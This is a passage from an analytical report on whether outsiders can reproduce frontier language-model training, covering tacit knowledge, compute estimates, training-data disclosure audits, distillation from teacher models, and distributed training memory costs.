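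One of the post's examples concerns mixture-of-experts models. Normally each token goes to the experts that the router scores highest, which can overload some experts and leave others idle. Engineers can balance the load by letting each expert choose its tokens instead, but then the treatment of an early token may depend on later ones. During training, this gives the model a little information about the text it is supposed to predict, which it will not have when people use it. The post repeats a rumour that this leak explains the disappointing performance of Meta's Llama 4.

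Another example is the original training of GPT-4, which reportedly went slowly at first because the chips added up their results in a 16-bit number format. This format holds eleven significant binary digits, so it cannot represent every whole number above 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives a result that rounds back to 2,048, so a running sum of ten thousand ones would stop there, at about a fifth of its true value. (The post gives the limit as 1,024, which is too low for this format.) A small run may never add enough terms to reach the limit, so the error can stay hidden until engineers scale up.

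These stories are hearsay from one person, and the post does not cite the companies involved. Marin provides firmer evidence, because training became unstable at 32B with the schedule that had worked for its 8B model. But Marin's later mixture-of-experts runs and the 400B Trinity Large had no loss spikes, though Marin at least had deliberately stayed close to designs it had already tested.

The argument from scale also supports the view less than it appears to. Nobody has experience of a new failure, but veterans are skilled at finding its cause because they know what to measure, which explanations to rule out and when to distrust a number. Once they have found the cause, they can usually explain it briefly. For example, a team that reaches the same scale a year later may need only the instruction "Do not add gradients in 16 bits." Diagnostic skill may well be decisive for a laboratory at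 the frontier, but followers need it mainly for faults that the leaders have not disclosed and for faults caused by the followers' own hardware or changes to the recipe.

### Secret, unrecorded or inexpressible

Much of what people call tacit knowledge is secret or unrecorded. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines the term broadly, as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not conveyed, or cannot convey, in words, formulas or diagrams. The table pairs the paper's five kinds of tacit knowledge with examples from model training and separates what is secret from what is unrecorded or inexpressible.

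| Kind | Why the learner lacks it | Example from model training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert holds it back, or a journal has no room for it | A company's exact data mix | Mostly secret |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not think to mention it and the learner does not think to ask | An outdated setting for encoding word positions | Unrecorded |
| Ostensive | Pointing or demonstration conveys it, but words and pictures do not | Which wobble on a live chart an engineer would ignore | Unrecorded |
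| Unrecognized | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | A default in old code that happens to keep a run stable | Unrecorded |
| Uncognized | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their first language | A sense of which strange result deserves a week's work | Inexpressible, at least for now |

A leak can pass on a secret, and a good log can capture much of what would otherwise go unrecorded, even if its author doesn't know which entries will matter. Training a model differs most from building a laser in this respect. The laser's circuit diagram left out the position of the capacitor, so each builder had to choose one. Training code contains nearly all the corresponding choices, including defaults whose importance nobody has noticed, and a team that runs the code unchanged copies them all. The Soofi consortium benefited from this when it adopted Nvidia's design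 and software together. The main gap is hardware, because code written for one cluster does not reveal rare calculation faults on another, such as the one Marin caught before its 535B run.

An employee who changes companies brings all of these kinds of knowledge at once, so you can't tell from a successful hire or a high salary which kind the new employer was missing. It may have been judgment built up over ten years, or one number that a former employer kept secret.

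The difference matters to anyone who hopes to monitor an agreement by tracking people. A single publication can put a secret permanently beyond control, and the same is true of unrecorded knowledge once somebody writes it down. Knowledge that can't be put into words spreads only as fast as people can learn it through practice or from each other.

### How to tell the cases apart

Collins's 2001 article describes a measurement made in Moscow that laboratories in the West took twenty years to reproduce. Physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an exceptionally long time after being set vibrating. The hard part was hanging the crystal so that it lost almost no energy through its support. In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but the group still did not obtain a comparable measurement. They succeeded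 in June 1999, after the Russian had come back for another week of long days in the laboratory. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Personal contact clearly helped, but this does not show that the knowledge could not be put into words. Collins himself suggests that a small addition to experimental reports would make results easier to reproduce. The visits also gave the Glasgow group confidence in the result, so they kept trying after failures that might otherwise have made them stop. To test whether the skill could be written down, someone would have had to record everything the Glasgow group learned and give it to a laboratory that had never met either team.

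The same procedure would work for training a model. Suppose capable engineers with no experience of large runs fail to reach a set target from the public record. They could then be given a leading laboratory's code, logs and internal documents, but no access to its staff. If they now succeed, the missing knowledge was secret. If they fail again, they could question an experienced engineer by telephone, and a fresh team could start with a full transcript. If the fresh team succeeds, the knowledge was merely unrecorded. If it also fails, and people succeed only after months of work beside the engineer, the knowledge probably cannot be put into words, or at least nobody has yet managed to do so.

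A less expensive test is to measure how long new employees take to become useful inside a laboratory that lets them read everything. Secrecy cannot explain a delay there. If the time falls as the laboratory improves its documentation, the missing knowledge had not been written down. If it stays at the several years that weapons designers reported, new employees probably need the practice itself. Even then, the delay may come from a lack of chances to practise rather than from the difficulty of the skill. Weapons designers could learn from only a limited number of nuclear tests, because these were expensive and politically sensitive. Someone learning to train models can make mistakes on small runs every day, but large runs are rare, and a person who has never had access to enough chips has had no chance to practise on one.

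## The view that compute and experiments, more than knowledge, decide who can train

A third view is that the main barrier is hardware. On this view, the public recipe is good enough to train a strong model, but few organizations can pay for the run, and fewer still can pay for the experiments that produce a better recipe. Open Athena comes close to this view when it says that few groups can afford to train at the scale of its largest model. If this view is right, most people able to train a near-frontier model work for organizations that have the chips, and publishing more reports would add few people to that group.

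### Open and closed runs compared

The estimate C = 6ND puts open and closed runs on one scale. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, in *Apertus*, give 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for the first version of their largest model:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Further training for version 1.5 raised this to the 7.1 × 10²⁴ given earlier. Exact parameter and token counts for the dense 32B model in *K2-Horizon* lower the earlier estimate slightly, to 4.2 × 10²⁴, which is still twice the total for the 375B-A23B flagship.

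Developers of closed models rarely publish N or D, so Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates the models' compute from other information. For GPT-4, it used the training hardware and the length of the run. For some other models, it had to infer compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by a company that develops coding models, lists 6ND totals for recent open-weight models. The last column of the table is calculated from the column before it.

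| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Apertus 70B | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | Fully open | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 | 6ND from *K2-Horizon* |
| Kimi K2 | Open weights | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 | 6ND by Magic |
| K2-Horizon 32B | Fully open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 | 6ND from *K2-Horizon* |
| Apertus 70B, first version | Fully open | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 6ND from Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
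| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 | 6ND by Magic |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open weights | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 10 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 80 | Estimate by Epoch AI |

None of the main fully open model families has used as much training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million. That estimate is uncertain because it relies largely on xAI statements that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

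Estimates for the closed models of 2026 are scarce, and Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of such growth after Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 400 times the Apertus total. This is an extrapolation, and individual models can fall well below the trend. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

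The table supports this view for the gap between fully open and closed models, but compute explains much less of the difference among models that anyone can download. DeepSeek V4 Pro took only about one and a half times as much compute as Apertus, and Kimi K2 took half as much as Apertus. Soofi S, which beat Apertus 70B in tests run by Soofi S's own developers, took less than a tenth as much. Different aims account for some of this, since the Apertus team used only openly available data and devoted about 40% of the training text to languages other than English. But at this scale, the recipe and data seem to matter at least as much as the size of the final run.

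Compute did not decide the outcome among the leading labs either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI, despite having the compute for the run, lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had.

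### What the final run leaves out

The figures above leave out the compute that companies use for experiments, failed runs, synthetic data generation, and training models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, by arithmetic |
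|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs with a formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

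For pre-training, they assumed a utilization (the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves) of 15% to 35% and a chip rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under the same assumptions and with the same type of chip, the Apertus pre-training run would cost about $8 million to $35 million. A government or a medium-sized company could pay that, but few university departments could.

The OpenAI figure is the least certain of the three. It comes from press reports about documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research compute, the cost of which was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. The cost of the final training runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5,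 Epoch AI considered 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Combined with its range of prices, the lowest assumptions give a cost of about $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, although the assumptions are unlikely to be all too low or all too high.

The shares measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle between experiments and jobs fail, so a dollar spent on research usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Dividing a model's 6ND total by 0.1 would therefore overstate the total compute used to develop it. Even so, final runs accounted for much less than half of the spending at all three companies.

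K2-Horizon gives an idea of how the rest of the compute is used. To choose the flagship's batch size, the team compared two settings on three small models and tried nine learning rates for each combination, for a total of 54 runs. Based on the results, they halved the planned batch size. Small sweeps like this take little compute, but other items take much more. The flagship's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, nearly 1% of its pre-training. Generating the synthetic data also took compute that 6ND does not count. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, so if a model with 30 billion active parameters (a size assumed for illustration) had written all 10 trillion synthetic tokens, it would have used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a quarter of the compute for the flagship's pre-training.

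Companies accept these costs because a mistake in the final run is more expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's article that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long run.

The view depends on whether a follower must pay for the same experiments. Denain and Wu list several ways to avoid them. A follower can read publications, pick up rumours, study how a leading model behaves, train on its outputs, or concentrate on an approach it knows is possible. If followers save this way, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models, although that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind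 those models. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't settle the question.

By the same numbers, a company in OpenAI's position in 2024 might have saved up to nine-tenths of its research and development compute if it had already known from a complete public record which ideas worked. The actual saving would be smaller, because a follower still has to generate data and adapt the recipe to its own hardware. A two-year-old record would also save only the experiments of two years ago. The cost of experiments therefore mainly hinders those who want to improve on the best published recipe.

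### Magic's claim of a fiftyfold saving

It is hard to know how far the best unpublished recipes are ahead of the published ones, because the companies that have them rarely describe the difference. Magic was unusually specific in September 2026, when it claimed that one of its models matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, for about $500,000. The claim is unverified, and Magic has not published the recipe, released the model, or stated its parameter count or number of tokens.

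Magic measured how well each model predicts text that it has not seen, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over all tokens) / (number of bytes)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction, and dividing by bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable. Magic's model, trained with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, matched DeepSeek's score of 0.202 on private program code. It did slightly worse on recent research papers, at 0.407 against 0.404, and better on worked mathematics problems, at 0.647 against 0.678. Magic fitted a curve through its own runs and estimated that its recipe could match DeepSeek's scores with 48 times less compute for code, 45 times less for papers and 127 times less for mathematics.

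Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, and another company, Fireworks, confirmed the scores of the comparison models. But nobody outside Magic appears to have tested Magic's own model. The company also concentrates on code and AI research and gives less weight to subjects such as local news, so the saving would probably be smaller for a general-purpose model. Good text prediction also does not guarantee an equally useful finished model. The model that matched DeepSeek's in text prediction solved 31% of a private set of competition problems after a short round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's finished model, which had presumably received far more such training, solved 65%.

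Most of the efficiency gain Magic reports is too recent for anyone to have repeated it, which is another reason for caution. Magic calculates that its September recipe is about 500 times as efficient as its recipe of late 2024, and it attributes a factor of 24 to the step from its July model to its September one, about two months later.

If the claim is nevertheless right, published recipes omit methods worth far more than the threefold gap in compute between Apertus and GPT-4. With the recipe, the compute used for Soofi S could train about three models that match DeepSeek's base model. The larger companies might have equally good methods, but outsiders couldn't tell because those companies don't release the base models needed for such a test. Knowledge could then replace a great deal of compute, which would contradict the compute view.

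Magic's account of how it found these methods gives the view more support. It attributes the gain to the combined effect of tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. To test each change, it trained three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and kept the change if the trend suggested it would still help at full scale. It also trained a model at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and one at full scale every few months. Small experiments alone were not enough, because many changes that improved tiny models did not improve large ones.

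The six runs for which Magic lists totals, from late 2024 to September 2026, used about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 86% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it excludes Magic's smaller experiments. DeepSeek also ran experiments, so the sum does not refute Magic's comparison. But it means that the $500,000 run was possible only after a series of much larger ones, and that somebody without the recipe could not have started with a run that small.

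### Compute as a condition for experience

Large clusters also give engineers the practice that the previous section described as hard to replace. When Magic first scaled up in late 2024, its runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", and the company had to track down bugs and find stable settings before it could work on efficiency. Engineers without the chips would not have encountered those failures.

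The K2 Team likewise drew on an earlier large run, K2-V2. Its method for choosing learning rates, its automatic monitor for loss spikes, and its decision not to divide the flagship's layers among different chips all came from that project. The team has published all three, so others can copy them. But when a run fails repeatedly at the same point, an engineer has to decide how far to roll back. The team deliberately left this decision out of the monitor, and had dozens of rollbacks from which to learn how to make it.

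Compute for training and experiments is very unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. With one million H100s, a laboratory could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A tenth of OpenAI's fleet, at 35% utilization, could finish a Grok 4-sized run in just over three months. Marin, by comparison, had 768 newer chips for its largest run.

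The compute view and the tacit-knowledge view partly merge if people learn to manage large runs only by managing them, because the places with the most compute will then also have the most skilled people. The match isn't exact, since Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably isn't in the hands of the frontier developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. A newcomer with enough money could do the same, which would test the two views. If compute matters most, the newcomer should catch up within a few runs, but if the decisive skill takes many years to acquire, it should need to hire people who already have it. Magic says it went from failed runs to trillion-parameter models in less than two years, but this is weak evidence about novices unless its staff were new to the work.

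Access to training runs of a given size will spread in any case. Epoch AI calculates that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the price of a fixed amount of compute halves about every 1.7 years. It estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP appeared in February 2025, and extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many more engineers will then have worked on a run of that size. But the cost of the leading runs is rising 3.5-fold a year, so problems that appear only at the largest scale will still arise first at the few companies that can afford it.

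## What reports disclose and omit about training data

A team with enough chips still needs trillions of tokens of text, and it can't tell from a finished model's weights what the developers trained it on. Competent outsiders can reproduce frontier training from the published record only if that record lets them assemble a comparable dataset.

### What a rebuilder needs to know

Anyone rebuilding a training corpus (the whole collection of text) needs a list of its sources and the date each was copied. Common Crawl, a public archive, has collected web pages repeatedly for years. Pages change and disappear between crawls, so naming the archive without the crawl dates does not identify the text.

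Programs then extract plain text from web pages and PDF files. For Olmo 3, Ai2 converted academic papers with its own tool, olmOCR. The output included 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each, which Ai2 used to train the model on long texts. A different program might lose the formulas or scramble the columns, so a list of the papers would not be enough to recreate this data.

The next step is removing repeated documents, or deduplication. *K2-Horizon* ranks 19 sources, from a mathematics collection at the top to large web crawls at the bottom. When a document appeared in several sources, the team kept the copy from the highest-ranked one. A different ranking would leave some documents in different sources, so the same mixing weights would produce a different corpus.

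Quality filters depend on similar details. The K2 Team scored its web pages with three classifiers, small models that judge the quality of a document. It sorted each classifier's scores into 20 buckets, numbered from 0 to 19, and used the highest of the three bucket numbers:

quality = max(b₁, b₂, b₃)

A document counted as good if any one of the three classifiers rated it highly. About 980 billion of the 6.75 trillion tokens reached the top bucket. If the team had averaged the scores, a document would have needed top marks from all three classifiers to get there. Someone rebuilding the dataset who knew only the classifiers' names could easily average the scores and end up with a much smaller collection.

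Mixing weights set the share of each kind of text in training. The K2 Team compared a mix with more web text against one with more worked examples like those used in fine-tuning. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the mix with more examples scored higher on average, 40.5 against 36.6. The team then trained 33 small models on each mix and extrapolated to a model of about 31 billion parameters. The team chose the web-heavy mix because its forecast score was higher, 57.4 against 55.1. But the forecast was for a model about 20 times larger than any in the fitted runs, trained on about 340 times more tokens. The team reports no full-size run with a rejected mix, so the choice may not have been the best. Other teams can use a published mix without repeating this work, provided that their model is of a similar size.

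The order of the text also matters, because developers usually save their best data for the end. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the technical report on Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain that they froze the list of datasets before each training stage. Their software calculates the order from the whole list, so changing the list partway through a stage would have made the software repeat some documents and skip others without warning.

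For synthetic data, a rebuilder needs the prompts, the name of the model that wrote the text (the generator) and the rules for rejecting bad output. The K2 Team had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write programming tasks. A model that receives the same request many times tends to produce similar tasks, so each prompt combined one of 1,304 algorithms and data structures, a snippet of real code, and random settings for difficulty, style and subject. The settings allow 50.3 million combinations:

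50.3 million × 1,304 ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁰ possible prompts

This total does not include the different code snippets. The team kept 259 million tasks. Someone using the same generator without the settings would probably get a far more repetitive collection.

### An audit of 41 releases

Few developers provide all of this information. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 model entries from 17 families. An entry is one release, or several variants that the developer documented together. Each entry could earn up to 24 points, one for each pre-training criterion that the developer's official documents met. The criteria come from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes.

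The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points, and the 14 entries with open data and code averaged 16.07. No open-weight entry scored above 10, and every entry with open data and code scored at least 14. Islam and Zaman considered access to data and code both when they grouped the entries and when they scored them, which explains some of the gap, so the scores on single criteria are more informative.

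| Criterion | Open-weight entries that met it (of 27) | Entries with open data and code that met it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of data processing | 14 | 14 |
| Methods of data processing | 10 | 14 |
| Ability to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
| Access to training code | 0 | 14 |
| Share of each subject area | 0 | 3 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
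| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

Developers of open-weight models usually state how much text they used but seldom where they got it. Only five of the 27 entries met the criterion on how the developer acquired the data. The zeros for the open-data group matter less to someone rebuilding a model, who can download the text and count the languages. Some developers report test overlap for selected tests, but Islam and Zaman gave credit only for reporting that covered all the relevant ones.

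Newer releases were not consistently better documented than older ones. In 24 comparisons between successive entries of the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed level seven times. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and later ones scored 5, 4 and finally 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. The first Llama report listed the sources and the share of training text from each, but the later reports have no such list.

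A model's total score can also stay the same while its developer's disclosures change. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, although Olmo 3 gained three points and lost three. One of the lost points was for disclosing the amount of compute used in the final training run. Yet Ai2 reports that pre-training and mid-training the 32B model, including its training on long texts, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. These figures are useful to someone trying to reproduce the model, even if they don't satisfy the full criterion.

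The Transparency Index scores developers rather than single releases, and it covers topics such as how people use the models. According to Islam and Zaman, the 2024 edition recorded improvements, while the 2025 edition found new declines and lasting gaps on data and compute. The audit's findings are similar, but they are only partly independent evidence because the audit takes its criteria from the Index.

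The audit has several weaknesses. ChatGPT collected the evidence and proposed the first scores. Both human authors then checked every score, but one after the other, so the earlier decisions could have influenced the second reviewer. They therefore did not calculate inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent scorers reach the same result. They also credited older documentation only when the developer explicitly stated that it still applied, so a score may fall because a developer stopped repeating something, not because it became more secretive. Most importantly, the authors did not test whether anyone could rebuild a model from the documents. A single missing item can prevent a rebuild while several others may hardly matter, so a score of 16 out of 24 does not mean that outsiders have two-thirds of what they need.

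### K2-Horizon, Olmo 3 and Apertus

The audit's search for models ended on 29 August 2026, before the release of K2-Horizon, which has one of the largest public records of any model family. *K2-Horizon* lists 21.6 terabytes of training data, including the team's processed web text and most of its synthetic text. It also lists 380 checkpoints, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

The 21.6 terabytes are only part of the pre-training corpus. The team also prepared about 9.4 trillion tokens from datasets that other organizations had published and about 1.9 trillion tokens of multilingual text, but it does not redistribute either. Someone rebuilding the corpus can download much of this material from the original publishers as long as they keep it online. The Arabic text would be harder to replace because it comes largely from a collection assembled for an earlier family of models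 called Jais.

Anyone who wants the 1.17 trillion tokens of mid-training and post-training data has to rerun the team's pipelines, which requires several large open-weight models. The team also made about five million requests to an outside web search service, which would return different results today. But a pipeline can be more useful than a fixed dataset to developers building their own model, because they can apply it to new sources and produce as much data as they need.

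One of these pipelines starts from about 21 million changes that programmers made to public software projects between 2020 and 2024. The records include the code before and after each change but not the programmer's reasoning. A language model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, writes a task description, the missing reasoning and a summary. A program then inserts this text between the real pieces of code. The resulting document resembles the record of an AI agent at work, although the model wrote none of the code.

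The report also records lessons from mistakes, which would otherwise have remained tacit knowledge. In every agent session from one large collection, the software project was in a folder named "/workspace". The model learned to look for that folder even when it did not exist, and its success rate fell by 40% on tasks that did not state the folder. In another collection, questions about prime numbers made up 4% of the mathematics problems but produced more than half of the answers that exceeded the length limit.

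Ai2 provides a more complete set of finished data for Olmo 3. Its pre-training corpus, Dolma 3, comes in two forms. The mix is the text Ai2 selected for training, with some documents repeated, and the pool is the larger body of cleaned text it selected from. Outsiders can use the mix to repeat the run or make their own selection from the pool. Ai2 also released pools of two trillion tokens for mid-training and 640 billion for long documents, the programs that processed them, and the datasets for each stage of post-training. For teams with little compute, it offers a sample of 150 billion tokens.

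The Apertus developers train only on openly available data and exclude anything behind a paywall. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers also reject datasets with licenses that forbid commercial use, limit use to research, or require users to share derived works on the same terms. A public spreadsheet lists the version and license of every dataset.

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to opt out of crawling. Because the Apertus team applies these requests to older crawls too, the corpus depends on when someone checks the files. Someone rebuilding the corpus two years later under the same rule would probably have to exclude more pages.

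The rule currently removes little text. Excluding material whose owners had opted out removed about 2% of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Accepting only domains whose robots.txt file was already in the team's database would have removed about 96%. The team cannot apply the rule everywhere because some image collections record only where a file was stored, not the page it appeared on.

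### Nvidia's Nemotron data

Nvidia falls between these projects and the developers that publish only weights. It has released part of the training data for its Nemotron models as separate datasets, including web text, code, mathematics and worked examples. These datasets are ready to use, but anyone trying to reproduce a Nemotron model would also need the data that Nvidia held back. To recreate the synthetic parts of the data, they would need the prompts and generators.

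Even this partial release has become important to other developers. Nemotron datasets account for about 7.5 trillion of the 9.4 trillion tokens that *K2-Horizon* lists from outside sources. About three-quarters of the tokens in the web portion are synthetic, mostly existing pages that a model has rephrased, translated or turned into questions and answers. Xu and colleagues used Nemotron datasets for about 22% of the text in the Apertus 1.5 training stage that had the highest-quality data. Marin had already relied on Nemotron web text for its 8B and 32B models.

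So the results of Marin, K2-Horizon and Apertus 1.5 are mainly evidence that outsiders can make good use of data that a large company has prepared and given away. They should not be counted as three independent demonstrations that outsiders can assemble good training data themselves.

The K2 Team filtered these collections to remove text written by the 72B version of Qwen2.5 and by Llama models. The team doesn't give a reason, though license terms are a likely one.

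### When one model writes another's training data

Fully open projects now use distillation on a large scale, training their models on text generated by another model, called the teacher. The table lists the teachers that generated some of the largest synthetic collections in *K2-Horizon*.

| Data | Generator | Developer of the generator | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to mathematics problems | Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 800 billion |
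| Solutions to mathematics problems | GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 424 billion |
| Study guides and dialogues rewritten from the Qwen3 solutions | GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 2.1 trillion |
| Programming tasks with worked solutions, for pre-training | GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 761 billion |
| Plans, arguments and other texts written from retrieved documents | GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 3.2 trillion |
| Reasoning inserted into real code changes | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 181 billion, including the real code |

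GPT-OSS-120B generated nearly 90% of the pre-training text in the table. For supervised fine-tuning, the team also used two newer models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 3 in the audit. All of these generators are open-weight models with private training data, so someone reproducing the work can trace a synthetic document to its prompt and generator, but not to the data the generator was trained on.

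Olmo 3 has a similar gap. Ai2 fine-tuned it partly on synthetic examples with long reasoning traces, and included some reasoning traces in mid-training. Ai2 released these examples, so anyone reproducing the model doesn't have to generate them again. But the audit gave Olmo 2 a point for documenting its dependence on other models, and did not give Olmo 3 that point.

The missing information makes test scores harder to trust. The K2 Team searched its training data for sequences of eight tokens that also appeared in test questions, and removed at least 88,625 documents. The team acknowledges that this method misses paraphrased or translated questions. If a model used to generate synthetic data was trained on a test, its output could include paraphrased questions from that test. Nobody can rule this out without that model's training data.

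Companies that train strong models have know-how that they don't publish, but distillation passes some of its benefit to other teams through the text that the models write. The K2 Team, for example, could train on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning without learning how OpenAI had taught the model to reason. A team that can download a strong teacher model therefore needs less documented knowledge than the complexity of a modern recipe suggests. Open weights are also practically impossible to withdraw once many people have copied them.

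Relying on a teacher model may limit how good the student model can become. The K2 Team has tried to get around this limit by giving the teacher an easier task. For questions about long documents, the teacher receives only a few short passages, about 2,000 tokens in total. The team then replaces the passages with the full document, which can be up to 512,000 tokens long, and trains its own model on the result. The student can then learn to find answers in texts that the teacher would have handled poorly.

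The team also tested a method for tasks that the teacher fails. A model first attempted 168,990 tasks and solved 54.1%. It then retried the tasks it had failed, with hints from a second model that could see the correct solution and the hidden tests but was not allowed to reveal them. The share of tasks with at least one successful attempt rose to 73.0%. Some of this gain may have come from retrying rather than from the hints, but the team does not report how many tasks a second attempt without hints would have solved. The method also works only on tasks that already have a correct solution.

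Some synthetic data needs no teacher model. The K2 Team supplemented web pages with questions that ordinary software could answer, such as how often a letter occurs. Xu and colleagues shuffled the sections of long documents and trained Apertus to restore the order. The answers are reliable and take little compute to produce, but the exercises cover a much narrower range of skills than the reasoning that large models can write.

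### Why developers withhold data

Copyright, competition and cost are the usual explanations for keeping training data private, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern of disclosure.

Cost is the weakest of these reasons for withholding data if a company already publishes weights. The final weights of K2-Horizon's largest model take up 758 gigabytes. If its 68 public checkpoints are all about that size, together they take up roughly 52 terabytes, more than twice as much as the training data. Reviewing licenses and writing documentation takes staff time, but adding a list of sources with their percentages to a technical report would cost little.

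Copyright is a better explanation for withholding the text itself. A developer that publishes a corpus distributes copies of other people's work, and even a detailed list of sources helps owners discover that the developer used their material. This fits Islam and Zaman's finding that developers of open-weight models often give the size of their data but rarely explain how they acquired it. Legal limits affect even very open projects. The K2 Team, for example, uses other publishers' datasets under their original licenses and does not redistribute them. Apertus is evidence that a developer can work within such limits and still train a large model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that randomly leaving some tokens out of the model's training objective strongly reduced word-for-word memorization without harming performance on other tasks.

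But competition explains better than copyright why none of the 27 open-weight entries met the criterion for access to training code, and why only ten met the one for processing methods. Copyright in the training text cannot be the reason, because a developer can publish its own filtering program without distributing anyone else's text. In the K2 Team's experience, the largest gains came from new and diverse data, while the best and worst data mixes differed by only about two points in its forecast for a 32B model. A company that has found a good way to produce such data therefore has a strong reason to keep the method secret. This evidence is indirect, and a company may also withhold code because it is untidy or works only on its own systems.

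The reason for secrecy affects who can get around it. A government project or a company that is willing to ignore copyright can collect much of the same web text that a competitor uses. But it would have to rediscover the competitor's filters and prompts, hire someone who knows them, or train on the competitor's output.

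## What public codebases teach about training on thousands of chips

Once a team has assembled its training text, it needs software that can train one model across many chips. Several companies and institutes publish such software, and some also explain their design choices. A newcomer can therefore start from a working system, but must still adapt it to its own model and keep it running when hardware fails.

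### Why one chip is not enough

The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters. For every parameter, the training program stores the weight itself, its gradient (the correction calculated from the current batch) and two running averages that the Adam optimizer uses to set the size of each adjustment. If each of these four numbers takes 4 bytes, the total is

379 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 6.1 terabytes

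The K2 Team used Nvidia's H200, a graphics processor (GPU) with 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 44 of them. In practice it needs more, because the program also stores activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that it reuses in the backward pass.

Engineers can save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them later. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, tested this on Ai2's new software for mixture-of-experts models. Recalculating every block of the network removed nearly two-thirds of the activation memory and lowered peak memory use by about a quarter, but made training about a fifth slower.

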